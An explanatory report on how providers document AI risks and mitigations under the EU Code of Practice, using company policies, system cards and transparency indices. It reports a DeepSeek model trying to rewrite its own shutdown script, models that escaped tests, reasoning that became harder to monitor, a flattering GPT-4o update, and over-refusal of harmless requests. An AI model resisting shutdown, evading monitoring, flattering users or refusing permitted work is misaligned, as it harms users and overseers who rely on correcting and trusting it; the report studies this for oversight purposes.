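The provider then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

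The provider decides what level of risk is "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but argues that providers can't freely adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they have to define the tiers beforehand. This is only a partial safeguard, because the Code lets a provider update its framework as long as it records what it changed and why. Some companies do so often; Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. A model document should therefore name the version of the framework that the provider applied and any threshold that has changed since the previous model.

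### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model or its use crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need, for weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
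| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |

The last one is the most exact. Anthropic uses "double the pace" to mean two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

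None of the four thresholds has a test score that determines whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show this. That is honest but hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. The table also has no threshold for cyberattacks or for manipulating large numbers of people, two of the Code's four compulsory risks. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy, so readers have to look elsewhere for its position on those two risks.

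OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their risk thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two levels, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore cross a cyber threshold under these two policies, while the third company's policy has no such threshold.

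The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument has some merit, but the change means that readers can no longer infer from a crossed threshold that particular safeguards are in place, so the document has to list them.

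Anthropic's policy requires the company to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make the added risk small. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight trust must explicitly approve the report. Other providers could usefully copy the first rule. They should make clear whether a rating supports the claim that a model is safe or only that it is no worse than what is already available.

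### Reading the risk entries of 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much a rating can depend on a scoring rule. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses during a capability test, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that OpenAI counted such refusals as successes.

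In a hypothetical test, a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes, a cautious rule that suits a test meant to avoid missing a danger. But a company with a different rule could report less than half that score for an identical model, so comparing two companies' results requires checking how each counts refusals.

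A second entry in the same card concerns the monitoring of Astra's reasoning, which had become harder and less reliable. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. It also said it wouldn't accept any further loss of monitoring ability. The decision may be defensible, but it should affect the rating. If a provider can see less of what a model is doing, finding no bad behaviour is weaker evidence than it was for the previous model, and any estimate of likelihood should have a wider range.

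The entry on automated research in Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is accurate but could still mislead a reader. Anthropic states that it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company. The policy's wording allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. But a customer who read only the system card would have missed the more important finding. A provider that rates a risk at company level should repeat that rating in the document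 on each model it affects.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer document from August that covers several models, rates many of its claims in words. It rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (present in nearly everything the model does) as "very unlikely". Each of the four supporting arguments has a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these may not be, because a model that could recognise when it was being tested might undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

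If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its case depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% gets a 2% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it (0.05 × 0.4). A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% gets 0.25%, an eighth as much. Providers that rate risks in words should put a range of probabilities, even a wide one, beside each rating, because otherwise two people can agree with a rating while assuming very different probabilities.

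### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms are hard to rate on any scale. Suppose the voice assistant talks to adults who stammer as if they were small children. This is humiliating, and for some users it will happen every day, but nobody is injured or loses money.

The provider can count how often this occurs, for example in 12 of 200 test conversations, but has no such count for its gravity. If one assessor scores the gravity as 2 out of 5 and another as 4, neither can show that the other is wrong, and averaging the scores to 3 hides the disagreement.

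I expect an invented score for a loss of dignity to do more harm than good, because it would make that loss look exchangeable for a small gain elsewhere. The practical argument for giving a number anyway is that managers compare entries, and they may rank one without a figure below one with 1,000 events a month.

The Council of Europe lets assessors use a qualitative method. It recommends that they consult the people most at risk and consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, a team in which nobody stammers may well underrate this harm.

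A good entry would therefore give the count, describe what the model did, and report what people who stammer said about it. The provider would then state in words how serious the harm is, explain why, and give the names or roles of those who decided. It should keep such harms out of any total score and require whoever approves the release to respond to each one separately.

### Disclosing judgement calls

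Every rating described here involves choices that better science alone wouldn't settle, such as how to count a refusal or how many harmful events are too many. Martino Lena argues that providers present many of these choices as if they were technical, which leaves outsiders with nothing to object to. The Code requires providers to justify some of them, including their criteria for acceptable risk, but gives them a lot of freedom over what to justify and how fully.

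In a piece published by Tech Policy Press in November 2026, she proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which such choices are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would add their own decisions to that list and explain the principles behind them. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could compare providers and challenge those that regularly choose differently from the rest.

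Companies might answer with stock phrases, as many already do in the ethics sections of model cards. A fixed list would make that easier to spot, because an official could compare companies' answers to the same question. The list could also go out of date as testing methods change, so the AI Office would have to keep revising it. Neither problem seems serious enough to reject the idea, since companies have already made the decisions and only have to write them down.

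For the health chatbot, the provider would have to explain at least why it required the doctors to agree before counting an answer as harmful (or why one doctor's objection was enough), why it considered 1,000 events a month acceptable, and why it stopped testing when it did.

When a provider stops testing can change the result. Suppose a provider tests each new version of a model with 300 questions and releases the first version that has no failures. If the changes between versions leave the true failure rate at 1%, each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 14 versions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one has passed. The provider could then truthfully report no failures in 300 tests, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem unless the document also mentioned the versions that failed.

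## Documenting mitigations and the risk that remains

Without further safeguards, the provider of the health chatbot expects about 1,000 harmful events a month. It has to document what it will do to reduce that number, how well each measure works and how much harm will remain. Readers also need to know where each measure acts, because a filter inside the provider's own chatbot doesn't protect people who use an app that a clinic builds on the same model.

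### Six places to act

Developers can act earliest by filtering the training data, for example by removing pages about making nerve agents so that the model never learns the details. The best evidence on whether this works is a comparison of two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that filtering works best when it removes material on a whole field of science. It works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. Model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to work out why results differ. Filtering would probably help the health chatbot only a little, since a model can give bad advice even if it was trained only on good textbooks.

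Developers can also train the model itself to refuse some requests or answer them more carefully. They should report how often it refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports both for cybersecurity requests in its coding tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

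Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check what users type and what the model writes. Testers can measure their effect by testing the model with and without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, so the guardrails cut attempts by about 70%.

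Access limits restrict who can use a model or some of its features. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. Evidence that vetting works might include how many applicants the provider turned away and how often approved users later broke the rules.

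Monitoring after release can catch problems that the other measures missed. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A provider can test its monitoring by planting fake cases of misuse and recording how many its staff notice, and how quickly.

Monitoring can also make a filter more effective. If a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). If the provider suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95^3). A document should therefore state whether a success rate is per request or per person.

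Finally, the provider can instruct downstream developers to take precautions, such as having a doctor review any advice about medicines. This takes little effort, but it reduces harm only if developers follow the instructions. A survey or audit of those developers could show whether they do.

### Outside the provider's product

Many of these measures stop working when someone uses the model in a different way. The table compares developers who use the model through the provider's API with people who download its weights (its parameters) and run it themselves.

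| Mitigation | Through the provider's API | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remains | Remains, but further training can weaken it |
| Training the model to refuse | Remains | Remains at first, but others can undo it |
| Filters | Remain only if the provider applies them to the API | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Access limits | Remain | Gone |
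| Monitoring | The provider sees requests, but often not the finished product | Gone |
| Instructions | The provider can cut off a customer who ignores them | The provider has little means of enforcing them |

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer of an open model also can't recall a faulty version. OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o, but it has no reliable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

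Filtering the training data is the most promising measure for open models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the harmful knowledge, making them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. But the maker of recruitment software in an earlier example used more than three times that many tokens, so a determined group could also exceed 300 million. Other methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model or make its safeguards harder to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these as "early-stage and technically demanding", and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also considers safeguards for open models immature.

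The document for an open model should therefore give the risk without any safeguard that users can leave out. For someone who downloads the DeepSeek model, the relevant figure is 40%, not 12%. DeepSeek adopted this principle in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It will test models without its online service's safeguards before it publishes their weights. If a model matches the world's leading models in a risk area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. The company keeps that record internally, so outsiders will have to trust its claim about the margin.

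### The health filter

Suppose the provider adds a filter that checks each health answer before the user sees it. Counting one answer per conversation, the model gives 50,000 harmful answers and 9.95 million sound ones a month. The filter stops 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the sound ones:

- Harmful answers that get through: 50,000 × 0.20 = 10,000
- Harmful events that remain: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200
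- Sound answers lost: 9,950,000 × 0.01 = 99,500

The filter prevents about 800 harmful events a month and blocks about 124 useful answers for each one. Although its error rate is only 1%, 71% of the answers it blocks are sound, because the model gives far more sound answers than harmful ones.

People who lose a sound answer can also be harmed. If one in 1,000 of them put off seeing a doctor and came to harm, that would add about 100 events and bring the total to 300.

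The estimate of 200 assumes that people still act on 2% of the harmful answers they see. That rate may be too low, because the filter probably catches obviously bad advice more easily, and people are more likely to follow advice that sounds sensible. If they act on 4% of the harmful answers that get through, 400 events remain.

The 80% figure is also an average, so the filter may stop a much smaller share of some kinds of harmful answer. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 harmful answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the filter stops 40% of those and 90% of the rest, it still stops 80% overall. But 6,000 dosage errors get through, and they cause 120 of the 200 remaining events. The provider might do better to build a second filter just for medicines than to improve the first one.

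A stricter setting might stop 90% of harmful answers and block 4% of useful ones. It would prevent another 100 events but block another 298,500 useful answers, or nearly 3,000 for each event prevented. The provider may reasonably decide against this setting, but the document should mention it. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording the options a developer considered and the reasons for its choice.

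### What an entry needs

An entry for the health filter might look like this, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Harmful health advice, including dangerous doses |
| Measure | A filter replaces answers it judges harmful with advice to contact a doctor or pharmacist |
| Where it applies | Our chatbot only. The API and the downloadable weights do not include it. |
| Measured effect | It stopped 160 of 200 harmful answers (80%), including 16 of 40 dosage errors. |
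| Test conditions | Model version 3.1, with typical user questions in English. Two doctors graded each answer without knowing what the filter had decided. |
| Side effects | It blocked 100 of 10,000 sound answers (1%). |
| Remaining risk | About 200 harmful events a month, or 150 to 260 allowing for chance in the filter test |
| Who maintains it | The head of the health product. The risk team repeats the test every month. |
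| What would trigger a change | A new model version or language, a result below 75%, or any death or serious injury linked to an answer |

The range for the remaining risk reflects only the uncertainty in the filter's success rate, which is plausibly between 74% and 85%. It does not include the wider uncertainty in the original estimate of 1,000 events.

To find 200 harmful answers at a rate of 0.5%, the doctors would have to grade about 40,000 typical answers. A provider could find them faster by asking unusually difficult questions, but it should disclose this, because the filter may perform differently on answers to those questions.

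If several measures address the same risk, the provider should also test them together. A second filter that stops 80% of harmful answers would leave 40 events a month if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but it would not reduce the number of events if both filters missed the same answers.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code, gives reasons to update the risk report besides serious incidents and new tools, including near misses, changes in how people use the model and better testing methods. Each update needs a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would also give each known safety hazard an identifier, as security researchers do for software flaws. A clinic could then check whether its version of the model includes the fix for a particular dosage error.

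### Two documents from July 2026

Claude Opus 5 is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. Anthropic states in the summary of the system card that the safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5 with one change. Opus 5 can look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, which helps people defend their own software. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers use that more often. A security company can learn from this what it can do with the model and why Anthropic set this limit.

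The summary is less informative about how well the safeguards work. Anthropic describes the rate of harmless responses as high and the rate of unnecessary refusals as among the lowest of any recent model, but gives no figures in that passage. The summary also relies on comparisons with other models, so a reader has to look up Fable 5 to learn what the safeguards are and the older Opus 4.8 to learn what "comparable" performance means.

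Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is clearer about side effects. Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on most tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that trigger its safety filters. Customers can therefore see roughly how much ability they lose when the filters are triggered.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the open-weight example, describes the provider's own mitigations mostly in one sentence: "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release." The card doesn't name these mitigations or compare the model with and without them. It mentions tests on versions with refusals suppressed, which is the right kind of test for an open model, but leaves out the results.

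The card does include scores from FORTRESS, a public safety test that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests and 95.9% on the harmless ones. The card doesn't define the scores, but higher seems to be better on both. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1%, which suggests it refused many of the harmless requests. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote about Opus 5, a different model that it probably tested on different questions, but it shows that "low over-refusal" means little without the test conditions.

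Thinking Machines Lab deserves credit for including a paragraph on residual risk in Inkling's model card. The lab admits that Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests, and advises developers to add their own filters and monitoring. But it doesn't give a rate, so developers can't tell how good those filters need to be. The card also omits who is responsible for the safeguards and what would lead to a review.

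Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) added that four outside organisations had examined the model and that the company had tested it by fine-tuning it to bring out its worst-case abilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is only a comparison, so readers can't tell from it how large the risk is.

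The company's instructions may also fail to reach developers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans fully automated decisions about jobs and healthcare, and makes developers responsible for what their own users do. But the card lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The operator of *Inkling*, an independent copy on Hugging Face, distributes the model under that licence and adds no restrictions on use, so someone who downloads the copy may never see the policy.

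Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called Thinking Machines Lab's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and reported that the model was trained on 45 trillion tokens. For a model with 41 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If that estimate is right, the company must give European regulators a far more detailed account than the public card.

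### Who is responsible inside the company

A filter gets worse without maintenance because the model, its users and attackers' methods all change. The Code of Practice therefore requires providers of systemic-risk models to divide responsibility for risk into four parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret this requirement. It focuses on defining the four responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries.

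The Code describes an arrangement that is presumed to be adequate. The last column applies this arrangement to the health filter, although the Code would require it only for systemic risks.

| Responsibility | Who has it | Task for the health filter |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | Question whether 200 harmful events a month are acceptable |
| Ownership | The executives in charge of research or products, and managers below them | Keep the filter working and respond to incidents |
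| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Repeat the tests and challenge the owner's estimates |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Check that the tests took place as described, and tell the board |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most. The head of the health product wants people to use the chatbot, and blocked answers annoy users, so someone with no stake in the chatbot's popularity should measure how many harmful answers get through. Small companies can use a simpler arrangement, but they still need an executive to support and monitor the work.

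Providers must describe in their company-wide safety framework who is responsible for what. The entry for each mitigation can then give a job title and refer to the framework. The European Commission also expects these people to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A manager responsible for a filter can't do that job without the computing time to retest it. The Code calls for a healthy risk culture and suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

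According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek can release the weights of its more capable models only if an ethics committee of at least seven people approves. The members come from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations teams. This brings in a lot of expertise, but some members may be judging their own work. The committee can invite outside experts, and doing so regularly would help.

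Auditors also have to decide how often to check each measure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that checks on the model and its filters go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new methods of attack. Checks on access controls and monitoring stay valid longer, and checks on who makes decisions stay valid longest. A yearly audit might be enough for the board committee, but the filters need testing much more often.

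### Details that would help an attacker

The provider has almost no reason to keep details of the health filter secret, because people who ask about a medicine want a correct answer and gain nothing by getting past the filter. The provider should publish the filter's weakness on dosage errors in full so that users can check doses with a pharmacist.

Filters against weapons or cyberattacks are different, because some users are looking for their weak points. Details that help someone find or repeat a failure are dangerous, such as the signs used in monitoring. Overall test results give an attacker very little. Anthropic's explanation of what Opus 5 blocks is a good model because it describes the limits to customers without explaining how the filters detect a violation.

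A public entry on cyberattacks could therefore read as follows, again with invented figures:

> Twelve security specialists spent 400 hours trying to get the released version to help with attacks. Our filters stopped between 90% and 95% of their 2,000 requests. The filters also blocked 0.5% of 50,000 ordinary programming requests. We have fixed the most serious fault the specialists found and are working on two others. The AI Office and an outside evaluator have the requests and the full results.

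Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave security details out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see those details, as the AI Office can under the Code.

The hardest cases are weaknesses that both attackers and customers would want to know about. Suppose a model's safety filter works much worse in one language. Publishing this would tell attackers which language to use, but developers who serve speakers of that language need to know that their products require extra protection. The provider could immediately restrict the riskiest features in that language, warn affected developers in confidence, and publish the result after fixing the filter. It should set a publication deadline at the start, because otherwise it could use a slow repair as a reason to keep the weakness secret indefinitely.

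## Checking a finished document

A finished document should be checked by someone who did not write it, such as a colleague from the risk team, a customer, a researcher or an official. Any of them can check whether an entry is complete, but checking whether the figures are true usually requires access to the model, and sometimes the legal power to demand the provider's records.

### A scoring sheet

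The sheet below gives each risk in a document up to ten points, two for each item.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | No harm described | A general failing, such as "inaccurate output" | What goes wrong, and who suffers |
| Evidence given | None | A result without the test conditions | Counts, totals and test conditions |
| Mitigation measured | No measure, or only a promise | A specific measure | Results with and without the measure |
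| Residual risk stated | Nothing | An admission that some risk remains | An estimate of the remaining harm, and where it applies |
| Date and version | Neither | One of them | Both |

Suppose that a model sometimes cites court decisions that don't exist. A weak passage on this might read:

> Version 4 is our most accurate model yet, with 80% fewer false legal references. Like all AI models, it can make mistakes, so users should check important information. We are working to improve accuracy.

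A strong one might read:

> Version 4.2 sometimes invents court decisions. Someone who relies on one may lose a case or have to pay a fine. On 3 November 2026 we gave the model 1,250 legal questions that users had asked in English, and two lawyers checked every reference. Without safeguards, 100 answers (8%) cited an invented decision. Our app looks up each reference in a court database, which caught 80 of the 100 and left 20 (1.6%). The app answers 200,000 legal questions a month, so about 3,200 answers a month still contain an invented decision. Our API does not include this check, so developers who use the API should expect invented decisions in 8% of legal answers.

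The weak passage scores 4, with one point for every item except mitigation. The strong passage scores 9. It loses a point on residual risk because it gives the number of wrong answers but not an estimate of how many people act on them.

Both passages could describe the same test, since a fall from 100 invented decisions to 20 is 80%. But a reader of the weak passage can't tell whether the rate fell from 8% to 1.6% or from 50% to 10%. A lawyer might accept a rate of 1.6% with some care, but would be foolish to accept 10%.

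The checker should list the risks they expect before opening the document, because a missing risk has no entry to score. If a provider writes four entries worth 9 points each and omits a fifth, serious risk, the average is 9 when only the written entries count and 7.2 when the omission counts as zero. Even 7.2 is too high if the omitted risk is the one most likely to kill someone, so the checker should report zeros separately.

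### Signs of a weak document

Boilerplate is the easiest fault to spot. Readers learn nothing about a model from a sentence that would be equally true of a competitor's, such as "Users should check important information", which has applied to every chatbot so far.

Every percentage should appear with its denominator. A filter that "blocked 90% of attacks" may have blocked 9 of 10 or 900 of 1,000. With 9 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, while with 900 of 1,000 it is probably between 88% and 92%.

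A large sample doesn't help much if the test was too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of how models handle false beliefs. Models did well when the belief was someone else's but much worse when it was the user's own, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 98.2% to 64.4%. In another benchmark, several leading models earned safety ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. In either case, a provider that published only the better result would mislead its customers, even though the result was accurate.

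Some documents report tests of a different version of the model than the one they describe. A card for version 4.2 may contain results from March, when only version 4.0 existed. The checker should compare the model name beside each result with the one in the title and, if they differ, look for an explanation of why the older result still applies. A small bug fix may not change a bias test much, but new training to refuse fewer requests could change almost any safety result.

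Missing updates are harder to notice because the document contains no visible error. The checker has to compare the document's date with the provider's release notes and with incident reports. If the provider last changed the document in April and gave the model access to payments in June, the risk ratings don't account for that access.

### Documents drafted by language models

Many providers will want a language model to write the first draft. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tests this on 48 models from Hugging Face. The researchers built one tool that rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template and another that writes a new card from the model's files and any paper about it.

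Of the 48 newly written cards, 26 were entirely correct. The rest typically had an error in one section, often speculation or a claim that the cited source did not support. Overall, the new cards closely resembled the human-written ones, but less so in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The paper about a model was by far the most useful input, while configuration files made almost no difference.

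These results may overstate how well the tool works, because the researchers chose popular models with detailed cards. They started with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models. Of these, 993 had a card, 926 had one in English, and only 231 of the English cards contained at least 1,000 words of description. A typical model on the site has far fewer users and probably less material for a tool to use.

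Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in the study. But if nobody ran a bias test, even a better model can only leave the results section empty or fill it with plausible, made-up results. Made-up results are worse than an empty section because readers will take them for evidence. Someone at the provider should therefore trace every figure and every claim about a safeguard in the draft to a test record, and delete any that have none.

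The rearranging tool may be more useful for checking a document than for writing one. The researchers instructed it to write "Not available" wherever the original card had nothing for a section of the template, so a checker could run a long, untidy card through it to quickly see which sections were empty. The tool put text in the wrong place in only 1.9% of sections. However, it lost a median of 4.5% of the information, or about 3 items from a card with 69, so the checker should search the original before concluding that a provider left something out.

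### Scoring the training-data summaries

EU law requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, and researchers connected with the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland have developed a way to grade these summaries. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) splits the official template into 242 questions, each of which tests one of six qualities. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension. Each question is weighted from 1 to 25 by how much a missing answer would matter. Both scores are then converted to grades, from A+ for 95% or more to F for less than 25%.

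Four of the questions concern the provider's name and contact details, and each has a weight of 5. Suppose a provider gives only a brand name and its general postal address. It earns 10 points for filling in both fields, which would be full marks if the check looked only for empty fields. It misses out on 5 points because the address doesn't lead to anyone in particular, and another 5 because readers can't trace the brand to a legal entity. The first loss lowers its transparency score to 10 out of 15 (C+), and the second lowers its usefulness score to 0 out of 5 (F).

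Several of the questions would suit any model document: whether it has a version number, links to earlier versions, marks what has changed, and is equally true of every model it covers. The last question is useful for a provider that publishes one card for a whole family of models.

The main weakness is that Blankvoort and colleagues assume for now that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A provider could get an A+ for a clear and complete description of its data that is false. They plan to lower a score if an error later comes to light, but that depends on someone finding it. The weights are also a matter of judgement, which they acknowledge.

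### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known scores cover companies instead of single documents. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. They score what each company discloses about its flagship model and its practices against 100 indicators, such as whether the company names the main sources of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 across 13 companies.

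| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because their customers ask more questions before they buy.

Risk is one of the better-covered topics, at least on the surface. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks. But they often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which can make a model look better than it is.

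The AI Index found that almost all the leading developers report results on standard capability tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model fixes software bugs, but few report results on standard tests of responsible AI. A provider may therefore publish many risk test results that customers can't compare with those of other providers.

The total score is a poor guide to ethical content. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern data, computing and the other resources used to build a model, so a company could earn a third of the points without mentioning any harms. Someone choosing a model for a hiring tool would learn more from the indicators on risk and mitigation than from the total.

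The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. The fall only partly supports Stanford HAI's statement that AI companies "grew less transparent this year", because the researchers also changed the index in 2025. They replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information as before could have lost points.

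The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists four companies new to the index: DeepSeek, which scored 32, Alibaba, which scored 26, and xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. In 2024, companies had used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The rise to 58 and the later fall therefore partly reflect how willing companies were to report.

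Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture.

### The regulator's check

The researchers who produced these scores can only ask companies for information, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it. European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has been able to request documents, get access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

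*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He infers that the Office now expects providers to have classified their models, drafted their documents, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about the duties that apply to that class.

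Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail, from an interview with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

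The Commission didn't send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. A missing summary was therefore enough to attract a formal request, and a provider could have avoided that risk with fairly little effort by filling in the template. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

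The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, about models that escaped from tests, were more pointed. The Act's scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had described this problem in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. A provider that admits a weakness in public should have a fuller explanation ready for officials.

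The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to be public, and neither does a count of the other companies that responded. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, even if nothing is wrong with its models.

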